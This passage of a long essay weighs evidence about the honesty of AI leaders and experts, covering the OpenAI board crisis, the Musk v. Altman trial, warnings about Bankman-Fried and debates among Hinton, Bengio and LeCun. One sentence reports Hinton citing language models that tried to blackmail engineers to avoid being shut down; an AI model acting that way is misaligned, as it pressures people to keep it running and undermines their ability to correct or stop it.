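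The memo gives some reason to doubt that here. The accusation concerned what Altman had told Murati about Kwon's view, and knowing about neural networks doesn't help anyone settle that. It does help a researcher judge better than most directors how much it matters if a model skips a safety review. A director who had telephoned Kwon would have known more about the accusation than Sutskever did. Much of what Altman's technical colleagues saw of him was his work as a manager, which their training gave them no special advantage in judging. Sutskever was a better witness to the conflicting instructions, because he had received some of them.

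### Why nearly everyone signed

By the end of the Monday after Altman's dismissal, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). It looked as if the staff had overruled the four directors. Sutskever had worked with these employees for years but had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

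The letter is weaker evidence of Altman's honesty than that percentage suggests. CBS News' *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to quit unless Sam Altman is reinstated* quotes the employees as saying they could not work for people who lacked "competence, judgement (sic) and care for our mission and employees", which is a judgement of the board. Most of the signatories had no way of knowing what Altman had told the directors, and someone who believed he had misled the board could still think it had handled the dismissal badly.

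Employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital planned to buy shares from them in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The South China Morning Post reported in *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* that the deal might collapse if Altman did not return. In *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, Clark, Holmes and Victor reported that three former employees who had hoped to sell now expected no sale or a lower price. The independent directors, by contrast, owned no shares in the company.

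The employees may still have been sincere, and many may have admired Altman. But an employee who doubted his honesty had almost as much reason to sign as one who didn't, so the likelihood ratio of a signature is close to 1. Even Sutskever, who had written the memo calling Altman a liar, signed. He said he did it to keep the company from being destroyed, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*.

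### Agreements not to criticise

Outsiders heard less from former OpenAI employees than they might have, because many had signed agreements never to criticise the company. Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Its reporter, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, explained that the agreement lasted for life and that even admitting it existed would break it. People who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo, the forecaster behind "AI 2027", gave up shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth to avoid signing. Under those terms, former employees' silence was hardly any evidence that they had no complaints.

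Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he "did not know this was happening" but should have. Vox then published leaked company documents. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* says that some of the documents containing the threat to reclaim shares reportedly had his signature, and Business Insider dates one document he signed to 10 April 2023. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI apologised and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it.

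An outsider can assess this episode fairly well, because Altman's denial and the document he signed are both public. His signature makes the denial harder to believe but doesn't disprove it, since chief executives sign many documents without reading every clause. A record of him discussing the clause would be much stronger evidence.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, was one of twelve former employees who asked in April 2025 to be heard in Musk's lawsuit. His declaration said that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Fortune's Sharon Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, reports that Markov also concluded that OpenAI's charter, which promised to put safety first, had always been a facade. The second claim needs much more evidence than the first, because someone who lies to escape embarrassment over a contract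 may still mean what they say about the company's purpose.

Markov has conflicting interests. He works for Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, but he told Fortune that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. Sutskever had a similar conflict when he testified. He had founded a competing company, but he still had a stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. A listener who discounted both men's statements because they worked at rivals would also have to give them some credit for speaking against their financial interest in OpenAI.

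### Amodei's notes

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which ran to 16,000 words according to *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). The reporters used Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes Amodei took while at OpenAI. Tech Brew says they alleged that Altman had repeatedly given low priority to safety commitments he championed in public. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), they summarized the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

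Amodei took the notes while he was still at OpenAI, so commercial rivalry between the two companies can't explain why he wrote them. But he wasn't neutral even then. Sutskever wrote in his memo that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Greg Brockman, a co-founder, fired. People in that sort of struggle tend to record only what their opponents do wrong.

The investigation also overlaps with the other evidence. A reader who had already heard about Sutskever's memo learned something new from Amodei's notes, but shouldn't have counted the memo a second time. The same problem affects "The OpenAI Files", a report by two watchdog groups. Nolan (2025) describes it as drawing on legal documents, press coverage and insider accounts. Such collections make accusations easier to find, but they can also make a few accusers seem like many.

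### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland in late April 2026. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose and enriched themselves by turning the organization into a business. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said the trial came down to "who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026).

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who said that Altman had misled or lied to people. The Standard reports that when a lawyer asked Murati whether, by autumn 2023, she thought Altman was honest, she paused for a long time before answering, "Not always." Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) attributes the phrase "toxic culture" to the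 recorded testimony of a former director who had voted to remove Altman.

By contrast, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, felt that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings, according to The Standard. Achiam and Murati could both be right, because they were describing different conversations. An executive who misleads people competing for power at the top of a company may have no reason to mislead anyone else. Achiam was still working for Altman, but he described only what he had seen himself, while Sutskever's memo often included things Sutskever had not seen.

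The jurors heard these reports secondhand. Murati had dealt with Altman for years, while the jurors had a video of Murati. To decide whether to believe her, they had to consider her manner, her motives and whether her account fitted the others. This was ubiquitous discrimination applied to the witness. Newspaper readers were one step further removed. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley appeared nervous and sometimes halting in her recorded testimony, but laboratory experiments on lying and truth-telling give little reason to doubt her account because of it.

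The trial did give outsiders information they could not get from a glance at a face. Witnesses spoke under oath, produced dated documents and had to answer hostile questions. A lawyer for the other side got Sutskever to say which of his accusations were secondhand, which someone who read only the memo might never have learned.

Written accounts of the cross-examination also let people compare questions with answers. Hairsine (2026), in *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*, describes Molo asking Altman whether he had misled people in business. Altman replied that he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. Molo said this was not his question and asked it again, and Altman said, "I do not think so." The first reply was a dodge of the kind Rogers and Norton's listeners often missed. It counts against him only slightly, because few executives could safely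 swear they had never misled anybody.

### What "no equity" left out

Molo also challenged Altman's 2023 statement to the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. According to Tech Brew, Altman acknowledged at the trial that he had an indirect interest through an investment by Y Combinator. He held no shares directly, so the statement may have been true if "equity" meant only that. But senators were asking about his money, so leaving out the indirect stake counts against his candour. How serious the omission was depends partly on how much the stake was worth.

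Altman also had holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, according to a document shown in court. The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) puts the holdings' total value at more than $2 billion. Altman said he had stepped back from the relevant decisions. Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board, testified that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts and had sent a note setting them out.

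Taylor was in a much better position than the senators to know what Altman disclosed, so his testimony deserves some weight. But The Mendocino Voice (2026), reporting on Altman's own testimony, says Altman agreed to return in 2023 only if the old directors left and the new ones "would work with me". A board formed on those terms would probably get on with him better than the previous one did.

In response to the trial, ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's documents before the company sold shares to the public, and a House committee asked Altman about the company's policies on conflicts of interest. Officials can demand documents that an ordinary listener cannot, so their findings could be more useful than another impression of Altman's character.

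### Musk as a witness

OpenAI attacked Musk's credibility in turn. In her closing argument, Eddy told the jury that no document and no other witness supported him, and that he had taken part in many discussions about a for-profit subsidiary before he left (Bloomberg, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, 2026). Altman testified that Musk had at first wanted 90% of the shares. He said he had not believed Musk's promise to hold control only temporarily.

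OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk was sometimes combative and told OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt that his questions were "designed to trick me". That reveals little, since an honest witness might well think the same of a hostile lawyer.

A takeover offer in February 2025 is more damaging. Taylor said a group led by Musk's company xAI had tried to buy OpenAI's nonprofit on behalf of profit-seeking investors, months after Musk sued to protect its charitable purpose. Taylor speaks for the other side, but the offer was formal and doesn't depend on his memory of a conversation. It makes it harder to accept that Musk's only concern was to keep OpenAI a charity, though he might say he was trying to rescue the organisation.

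Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that some former colleagues said Musk had a hot temper and lacked the technical competence to oversee AI development. Neither complaint is about honesty, and the second is a technical judgement, so it isn't an example of domain-specific discrimination. The American Bazaar (2026) describes Achiam's account of a tense staff meeting with Musk in February 2018. Fifty or sixty people were there, so others could contradict Achiam if he got it wrong.

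Sutskever's evidence about Musk is useful because he was not simply taking Altman's side. He said he had admired Musk as an entrepreneur, but that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive" to him. Altman, who had more reason to attack Musk, still called him a "critical contributor" to OpenAI. These remarks make Musk look ambitious and, at the start, valuable to the company, but they are weaker evidence of whether he told the truth.

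### A verdict about dates

On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. Sharon Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. The jury also did not decide who had been truthful.

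Molo had told the jurors that OpenAI could not win unless they believed Altman, but it won on a three-year time limit, which they could apply whatever they thought of him. The verdict is therefore not proof of Altman's honesty. The jury also never said whether it accepted Musk's account, so Musk, who said he would appeal, can't claim that it believed him but let Altman off on a technicality.

### How many separate accusers?

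A lawyer chose which eight witnesses to mention, so their number is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a chief executive who is about as honest as most has worked closely with 100 people, each with a 5% chance of feeling misled. A lawyer who needs four witnesses who felt misled would find them about 74% of the time. If the executive were seriously dishonest, the lawyer would almost always find them. Four such witnesses would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1.35, and should raise a listener's suspicion of serious dishonesty from 30% to only about 37%.

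That would be too generous to Altman, because his accusers included his chief technology officer and three of the four directors who removed him. The only other members of that board were Altman and Brockman, so these were not critics whom a lawyer had picked from a crowd. But Sutskever testified that he had been waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and that a series of departures had created one. A board from a year or two earlier might have reached a different conclusion from similar evidence.

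The accusers were also less independent of one another than they seemed. Murati supplied most of Sutskever's screenshots, and Toner said that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point for the decision to remove Altman. If Murati had misunderstood an incident, the mistake could have passed to Sutskever and then to the directors. On Alvin Goldman's account of agreement among experts, the directors' agreement adds weight only to the extent that they could have caught such a mistake. They had discovered some matters on their own, which gives their agreement some weight. Sutskever suggested people they might talk to in his memo, but he didn't know whether they had.

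Rivalry and grievance don't explain everything. Toner had published an article in October 2023 that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He and Altman had discussed asking her to leave the board, and she may have resented that discussion if she knew about it. The board named Murati interim chief executive when it dismissed Altman, but that doesn't show she wanted the job. A suspicious reader can find a motive for nearly anyone involved, including Altman's defenders.

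Documents from before the crisis are harder to explain that way. In September 2022 Murati wrote a memo, meant only for Altman, complaining that constant panic about projects and people created "chaos and churn". In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Altman that they did not trust his judgements during negotiations over control of OpenAI, and asked whether artificial general intelligence was truly his main motivation. Brockman later became Altman's closest ally and co-defendant, so a lasting grudge can't explain his part in that message. Both documents show that close colleagues were already uneasy about Altman, but neither contains an accusation of lying.

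### Amodei and Hassabis

There is much less insider evidence about Amodei, and most of the direct evidence comes from Sutskever. He testified that Amodei's conditions for running OpenAI's research seemed unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright, though he admitted he didn't know exactly what they were. He also described a call on the weekend after Altman's dismissal about merging OpenAI with Anthropic under Anthropic's leadership. Amodei and his sister Daniela were on the call, and Sutskever recalled that Anthropic's side was excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles. He did not know whether Anthropic or Toner had reached out first.

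If Sutskever's memory is right, Amodei wanted more power than he had, but Sutskever does not say in that account that Amodei deceived anyone. On the favourable side, Amodei and six other OpenAI leaders left to form Anthropic, and those six had already seen him at work. Their choice suggests that they trusted him, though they may have cared more about the plan than about him. If Coxon is right that executives speak more fearfully in private, at least some of the industry's public warnings are restrained, though the claim is not about Amodei in particular.

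Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, seems to have no comparable public record, good or bad. This doesn't show that he is more candid than Altman. OpenAI's founders fell out over who would control the company, and the lawsuit that followed made their messages public. If a court questioned Hassabis's colleagues in the same way, it might hear complaints or very few.

### Candour and the larger danger

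Listeners have good reason to want corroboration when Altman makes a claim about OpenAI that could benefit him. For example, if he says that a new model passed its safety tests, it would be reasonable to ask for the results. Several people who worked closely with him came to distrust him, and the documents about exit agreements and his indirect stake show that some of his public statements were at best incomplete. The evidence for a "consistent pattern of lying" is weaker, because much of it came through Murati and the memo's author did not check it.

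Most of the accusations against Altman concern what he told directors and executives, rather than what he tells the public about AI's dangers. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that in two years at the company he never found "a smoke-filled room" where people laughed at those who took safety seriously, though he allowed that he had mostly dealt with people who cared about safety. His account counts against the theory that what OpenAI says about safety is all cynical marketing, but he wasn't in a position to say whether Altman was honest with the board.

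Even strong proof that Altman was dishonest would not settle whether AI poses a catastrophic risk. It would make his warnings and reassurances weaker evidence, but it would not affect the warnings of people who distrust him, such as Amodei, whose notes helped make the case against him. The court also heard no evidence that could have settled the question. Gonzalez Rogers made it clear early on that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

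A leader's candour could still affect the size of the danger, because a company whose head hides bad test results is more likely to release something harmful. Evidence about Altman's conduct can therefore reasonably change what a listener expects of OpenAI, though it does not show whether his opinion about extinction is correct. Sutskever told the lawyers that whoever ends up in charge of artificial general intelligence will most likely be very good at handling power. He compared the choice of such a person to "choosing between different politicians", and thought it would be very hard, though not impossible, for a saint to get the job.

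## Safety researchers and skeptics judged by people who know them

OpenAI's executives could catch Altman in a contradiction by comparing what he had told each of them. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have had far longer to judge one another, but comparing their accounts of one another would not settle their disagreement.

### Three old friends

LeCun sought out other neural-network researchers in the 1980s, when most scientists had given up on the subject. Heikkilä reports in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, an interview for the Financial Times, that LeCun found intellectual "soulmates" in people like Hinton, whom he later joined in Toronto as a junior researcher. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun recalls how he, Hinton and Bengio set out around 2010 to revive interest in the field, which they renamed deep learning. He also credits Bengio's laboratory with making people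 notice attention mechanisms, now a central part of language models. Each man has watched the others defend an unpopular idea for years and turn out to be right, so it would be hard to find people better placed to judge one another's expertise in this field.

They argued about extinction in public in 2023. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, had said that big technology companies were lying about some of AI's risks to get rules that would hurt their competitors. According to VentureBeat, LeCun replied that lying was "a big word that I haven't used". He thought some technology leaders were genuinely worried, but wrong, and had "an unwarranted superiority complex". But he had just described his employer, Meta, as the one big company "not lying about AI existential risk", which suggested that the others were. He was gentler with his fellow laureates, and posted a photograph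 of the three of them with a caption saying that people can disagree about important things and still be good friends.

Hinton talks about LeCun in much the same way. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he called him "my friend Yann LeCun, who was a postdoc with me" and said LeCun thinks people will always control these systems because they build them. Hinton replied that anyone who claims to know just what will happen is "talking nonsense". Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) summarises another interview, in which Hinton put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20%. He rejected LeCun's optimism partly because language models had already tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down.

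Bengio has talked more about himself. In May 2023 he said he felt "lost" over his life's work (Pringle, 2023, *One of A.I.’s 3 ‘godfathers’ says he has regrets*), and later that year he wrote that the risks kept him up at night, especially when he thought about his grandson. He and Hinton joined 22 other experts in proposing that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, so he presumably respects Hinton's reasoning, at least on that point.

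LeCun's remarks are useful evidence of Hinton's candour. He has known Hinton for about four decades and treats him as honest but mistaken, even though LeCun's own case would be stronger if the warnings were a ploy. This evidence is somewhat weaker because people are slow to suspect their friends. LeCun is harsher about people he is not known to be close to, such as Amodei. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he said that many "doomers" hold their views because they don't think people are fundamentally good. That explanation hardly fits Hinton, who says he fears machines cleverer than people, however good the people are.

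Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have known each other for decades, yet at least one of them has failed to recognise good long-run judgement in another. If LeCun is right that the danger is negligible, Hinton and Bengio have made this mistake about him, and if he is badly wrong, he has made it about them.

Some people who worked near Hinton are less admiring. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whom Google had forced out, told Fortune (2023) that it was "a privilege" for him to jump past existing harms, such as discrimination and non-consensual pornography, to something farther off. She was objecting to which dangers he chose to speak about, so someone could fully agree with her and still think he was right about extinction.

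### What LeCun's friends could ask him

The laureates disagree about fewer things than headlines suggest. LeCun says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day match humans in every domain. He doubts that today's language models will lead to such machines, and he thinks people will stay in control of them.

In his conversation with Manyika he gives three reasons for doubting language models:

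- A model can give a probability to every word that might come next, because there are only so many words. Nobody can do this for every possible next frame of a video, so LeCun thinks a system has to learn which details to ignore before it can predict the physical world.
- A pure language model has no "world model", meaning a way of predicting what state an action will lead to. It therefore can't plan by searching for the actions that would bring about a goal.
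- Experts can train a model on common questions, but there will always be a "long tail" of unusual ones, on which it may produce nonsense.

The third reason is awkward for him because he assured his audience in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. If training can't cover every unusual question, it presumably can't cover every dangerous one either. He might reply that today's models have too little knowledge for the gaps to matter, or that the systems he is designing would be easier to control. These would be new arguments, and the second is about machines nobody has yet built at full scale.

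Anyone can find this tension by comparing the two statements. Hinton or Bengio could also ask him about it over dinner and learn whether he had thought it through, which would be worth knowing, but they would still have to judge his answer on its technical merits.

### A small world of safety researchers

Many safety researchers know one another, much as the laureates do, often through effective altruism. The same people turn up as funders, authors and advisers. The FTX Future Fund, for example, gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. When its staff resigned in November 2022, five people signed the resignation statement. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*, a vivid forecast of rapid AI progress. Another was Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism.

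People in such a world can see habits that outsiders seldom see. A few appeared in the online discussion of MacAskill (2024), *Personal reflections on FTX*. One commenter remembered giving FTX a 10% annual chance of collapsing without customers losing their deposits. After someone asked a question, the commenter checked an old log and found that the 10% had been for customers losing money. The commenter also found that they had cut the forecast to 5% in March 2022, eight months before FTX collapsed. They published both facts and added that the forecast had been about hacks and bad investments, not fraud.

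This is good evidence that the commenter is careful and willing to be corrected. A colleague might see something like it every month, and so could reasonably put more trust in the commenter's account of an experiment. But someone can keep honest records of their forecasts and still start from a mistaken idea of what advanced AI would be like.

Closeness also gives people reasons not to examine each other's arguments closely. A researcher may owe a job to the person whose argument they are judging, or may depend on the same funder. If everyone defers to two or three respected figures, a newcomer will hear the same opinion from many people who are only repeating it. None of this requires bad faith, as in Nguyen's runaway echo chambers. It is hard to measure how much this affects what safety researchers believe about extinction, and the best-documented failure in these circles is about money.

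### The warnings about Bankman-Fried

The case of Bankman-Fried, a donor and trader whom nobody needed to trust about AI, tests whether people in effective altruism could recognise dishonesty in one of their own. That ought to be easier than recognising a bad argument about superintelligence.

Sam Bankman-Fried met MacAskill in 2013, while still a student, and MacAskill persuaded him to earn a lot and give it away. In 2017 he and Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, started a trading firm, Alameda Research. It raised its first money from donors in the movement and hired mostly from its members. In April 2018 four of its executives asked him to resign. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* quotes the document they prepared for the meeting: "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". They also accused him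 of misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. He refused, so they left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

TIME reports that in the weeks before that meeting and the months after it, Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill; Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund; and Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes. FTX collapsed in November 2022 with more than $8 billion of customers' money gone, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

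The people who had worked with him were largely right about his character. None of them predicted a crime on that scale, but they had seen him hide shortcuts and had found that the firm didn't know how much money it had. Their firsthand knowledge was a good guide, and the failures came mostly when others had to act on what they had been told.

A senior member of the movement told TIME that some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of earlier disputes at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Others treated the matter as one person's word against another's, though half of Alameda's staff had quit. Naia Bouscal, an engineer who had left Alameda, recalled that MacAskill took Bankman-Fried's side and "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call. Bouscal had heard about the call from Mac Aulay right afterwards. MacAskill later said that he had contacted the person concerned, who agreed that the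 conversation was heated but didn't think he had meant to intimidate anyone.

A larger disagreement concerns what the warnings contained. MacAskill remembers hearing that Bankman-Fried was reckless, bad at handling conflict and uninterested in management. TIME's sources say they stressed his dishonesty, and a commenter asked MacAskill why his list left that out. MacAskill was recalling conversations from about six years earlier, with his reputation at stake. Most of TIME's sources were anonymous, and events had just proved them right. The 2018 document supports their account of what the executives believed, but it doesn't show what anyone told MacAskill.

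### Why the doubts faded

The people who left Alameda had said that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy and that his business would fail. When Alameda and FTX appeared to make him one of the richest young people in the world, many of them gave up both claims. One wrote in 2023 that they had "just conceded epistemic defeat".

They conceded too much. His success was good evidence against the forecast but only weak evidence that he hadn't lied, since a dishonest trader can also get rich. A listener would make the same mistake by overlooking that a laboratory head had misled colleagues just because the head's predictions about AI had come true.

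MacAskill says the former critics' behaviour reassured him. In 2022 some of them advised the Future Fund or accepted its grants, and some traded on FTX or kept a large part of their savings there. A commenter called this "completely meaningless", because staying friendly with FTX meant staying close to its money. That is fair about the grants, but people don't usually leave their savings with a firm they expect to steal them. The critics who kept savings on FTX had probably stopped worrying, though perhaps without good reason.

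In less than nine months, the Future Fund gave over $160 million to effective altruist causes, including more than $33 million to organisations connected with MacAskill. One early employee had seen Bankman-Fried's behaviour and kept quiet. TIME reports that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement and his friendship with MacAskill discouraged people from speaking, particularly if they hoped to work for the movement's organisations. The New Yorker's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* concluded that the leaders couldn't have known FTX would collapse but had every incentive to ignore warnings.

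The mistake then spread because people deferred to each other's judgment. When MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk in 2022, Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him. "Very much so!" MacAskill replied. Musk got a friend's opinion but none of the doubts that friend had once heard. One commenter thought MacAskill had himself relied on Beckstead to check. Another said they had told someone several specific worries, including that FTX was propping up the price of its own tokens, and later found that the person had forgotten most of them.

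Outsiders judged Bankman-Fried no better with the cues they had. He dressed shabbily, ate no animal products and drove a Toyota Corolla, which MacAskill publicly called "awesome". Ryan Carey, replying to MacAskill's post, argued that this apparent frugality gave Bankman-Fried cover. Professional investors backed him. In March 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year at 1.3%.

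The case of Nishad Singh, another executive who took part in the fraud, is worse for local discrimination because there was no history of warnings about him. MacAskill says that everyone who described Singh to him called him kind, thoughtful and honest. When MacAskill asked Singh why the company's leaders lived in such luxury in the Bahamas, Singh said that there was hardly anywhere else suitable, and MacAskill believed him.

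MacAskill now thinks that collecting people's opinions of Bankman-Fried would have helped a little, and that knowing FTX had no working board, no risk department and no chief financial officer would have helped a lot more. A donor or journalist could have asked about those things without judging anyone's character. The equivalent questions about a safety organisation would be who funds it, whether anyone outside it repeats its experiments, and whether its junior staff can publish results that embarrass the founders.

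This is only one case, remembered because it ended so badly, and members of the movement may have quietly turned away other dishonest donors. But a bank run eventually exposed Bankman-Fried's lies to everybody. If friends in safety research are overrating one another's arguments about extinction, they can't expect a comparable event to reveal the mistake in time.

### LeCun at Meta

Most of the firsthand testimony about LeCun's last years at Meta comes from LeCun himself. He told Heikkilä that he had joined in 2013 on condition that he could keep his university post, stay out of California and publish his research. In 2025, after a disappointing version of Meta's language model Llama, Mark Zuckerberg brought in Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old head of a data-labelling company, to lead a new AI division. According to Fortune (2025), LeCun then had to report to Wang instead of the chief product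 officer.

LeCun said that staying at Meta had become politically difficult and that the new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled", meaning convinced of the promise of large language models. He was sure many people there would like him to stop telling the world that such models were a dead end for superintelligence. "My integrity as a scientist cannot allow me to do this," he said.

People leaving a job after a reorganisation tend to describe it this way, but some of his account doesn't depend on his word. He criticised language models in public while Meta was spending billions on them, which is better evidence of candour than criticising them after he left would have been. He now has a business built on that opinion, but his earlier criticism is also evidence that he held it before he started the company.

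LeCun's remarks about Llama 4 are less impressive. He admitted that its published test results "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different versions of the model for different tests. The Decoder points out that this had come out almost immediately after the release in April 2025, so LeCun was confirming, as he was leaving, what critics had already found. An insider's confirmation is still useful, but it took less courage than an early disclosure would have.

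A colleague who watched him resist Zuckerberg's plans would have learned that he says what he thinks, but might have found it hard to tell whether he was independent or just stubborn. He said of Wang, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do," which either an independent or a stubborn person could have said.

### Marcus and the people he annoys

LeCun and Marcus both taught at New York University, but LeCun said in an older interview, *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*, that Marcus "has never contributed anything to AI". In 2022, LeCun and Hinton publicly rejected the claim by Marcus and others that deep learning had "hit a wall".

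LeCun now says that language models are a dead end on the way to superintelligence, which sounds much like Marcus's view. They differ in that LeCun wants to replace language models with another kind of neural network, while Marcus's complaint was about deep learning more broadly. Still, someone who had dismissed Marcus on LeCun's word would have dismissed a conclusion that LeCun partly shares. Experience building things in a field is relevant to how much someone understands it, but a critic can notice that a machine fails without having built one.

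Marcus's exchange with Habryka over his seven predictions is better evidence of how Marcus argues, since people who fear being checked don't usually ask a critic to grade their work. Strangers can read the whole exchange and judge both men for themselves.

Marcus is also less of a skeptic than his reputation suggests. In the post where he claims vindication over Altman, he asks whether readers would want Altman alone to decide whether to release a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack, and says he wouldn't. So he takes at least some large dangers seriously, though he doubts much of what the companies say about their progress. Someone who noticed only his scorn for hype could easily miss this.

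### What prizes and tone leave out

Later honours don't distinguish the laureates any better than the Turing Award does. The Royal Academy of Engineering lists all three, along with Huang, among the seven winners of the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize. Hinton also won a Nobel Prize, but for work on neural networks, not on extinction risk.

Hinton and LeCun have both been right against the majority, so that history doesn't distinguish them either. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* introduces an interview in which he explains why he is used to being the "only one in the room being right". TIME's *Yann LeCun* says that people mocked his ideas for decades before they became the basis of today's AI. Such an experience might teach anyone to trust their own judgement when colleagues disagree, which would help LeCun if he is right about language models but make it harder for him to notice if he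 is wrong. Weber was also a founder of his field, and he kept going after the others had stopped believing him.

Tone depends on the setting more than readers may realise. LeCun told the Financial Times flatly, "I'm not wrong." In the conversation with Manyika, he said he had been surprised by how well simple prediction worked for text, after working for at least ten years on applying the same idea to video. Someone who had read only the newspaper interview would think him less willing to admit surprise than he is. His colleagues have presumably heard him speak both ways, which should keep them from making this mistake.

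Consistency is just as hard to interpret. LeCun has held much the same view for years, while Hinton changed his mind about how soon the danger would come. A friend of Hinton's might know whether he did so after careful thought or after a fright. Outsiders mostly see the change, which they can take as open-mindedness or unreliability depending on whom they already agree with.

### Do skeptics know the arguments?

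Safety researchers sometimes say that skeptical experts have never properly studied the case for worry. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by asking 111 AI experts, most of them academics, how well they knew various ideas and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI. Field had emailed about 1,090 people, and roughly 10% responded.

All of them knew something about machine learning algorithms, but many did not know the vocabulary of safety research. 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Only 21% knew it at least fairly well. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.)

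People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated (correlation −0.23). Of those who knew about scalable oversight, meaning ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those who knew less about it.

Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from real disagreement with it. That is possible, but a correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity with the idea accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, with people who already find the danger plausible being more likely to read about it. Nor does a link between familiarity and belief show that the belief is true. People who know the technical terms of astrology,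 for example, are probably more likely than average to believe in it.

The most concerned experts knew slightly less about machine learning than the others, so a skeptic could argue just as fairly that worry comes from not understanding the technology. Both differences might only reflect what people in each specialty talk about at work. Someone who joins a group of safety researchers picks up their terms and their fears together, and the survey can't show which came first.

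The sample makes it harder to choose among these explanations. Most of the safety researchers came through a Cambridge fellowship that Field also held. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions. People with strong opinions either way may also have been more likely to reply.

Field ran a small experiment in which participants read a randomly chosen short passage, which was either one of three warnings, including an extract from *Situational Awareness*, or a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Their opinions hardly changed, and Field could not show that any of the passages had an effect. One might expect a larger change if lack of information were the main problem, but a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of familiarity. A better test would be to pay skeptical experts to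 study the safety literature for a month, pay worried ones to study its critics, and ask both groups for their opinions again a year later.

LeCun's views are also unlikely to come from unfamiliarity with the case for worry. He has heard it for years from two people whose ability he doesn't question.

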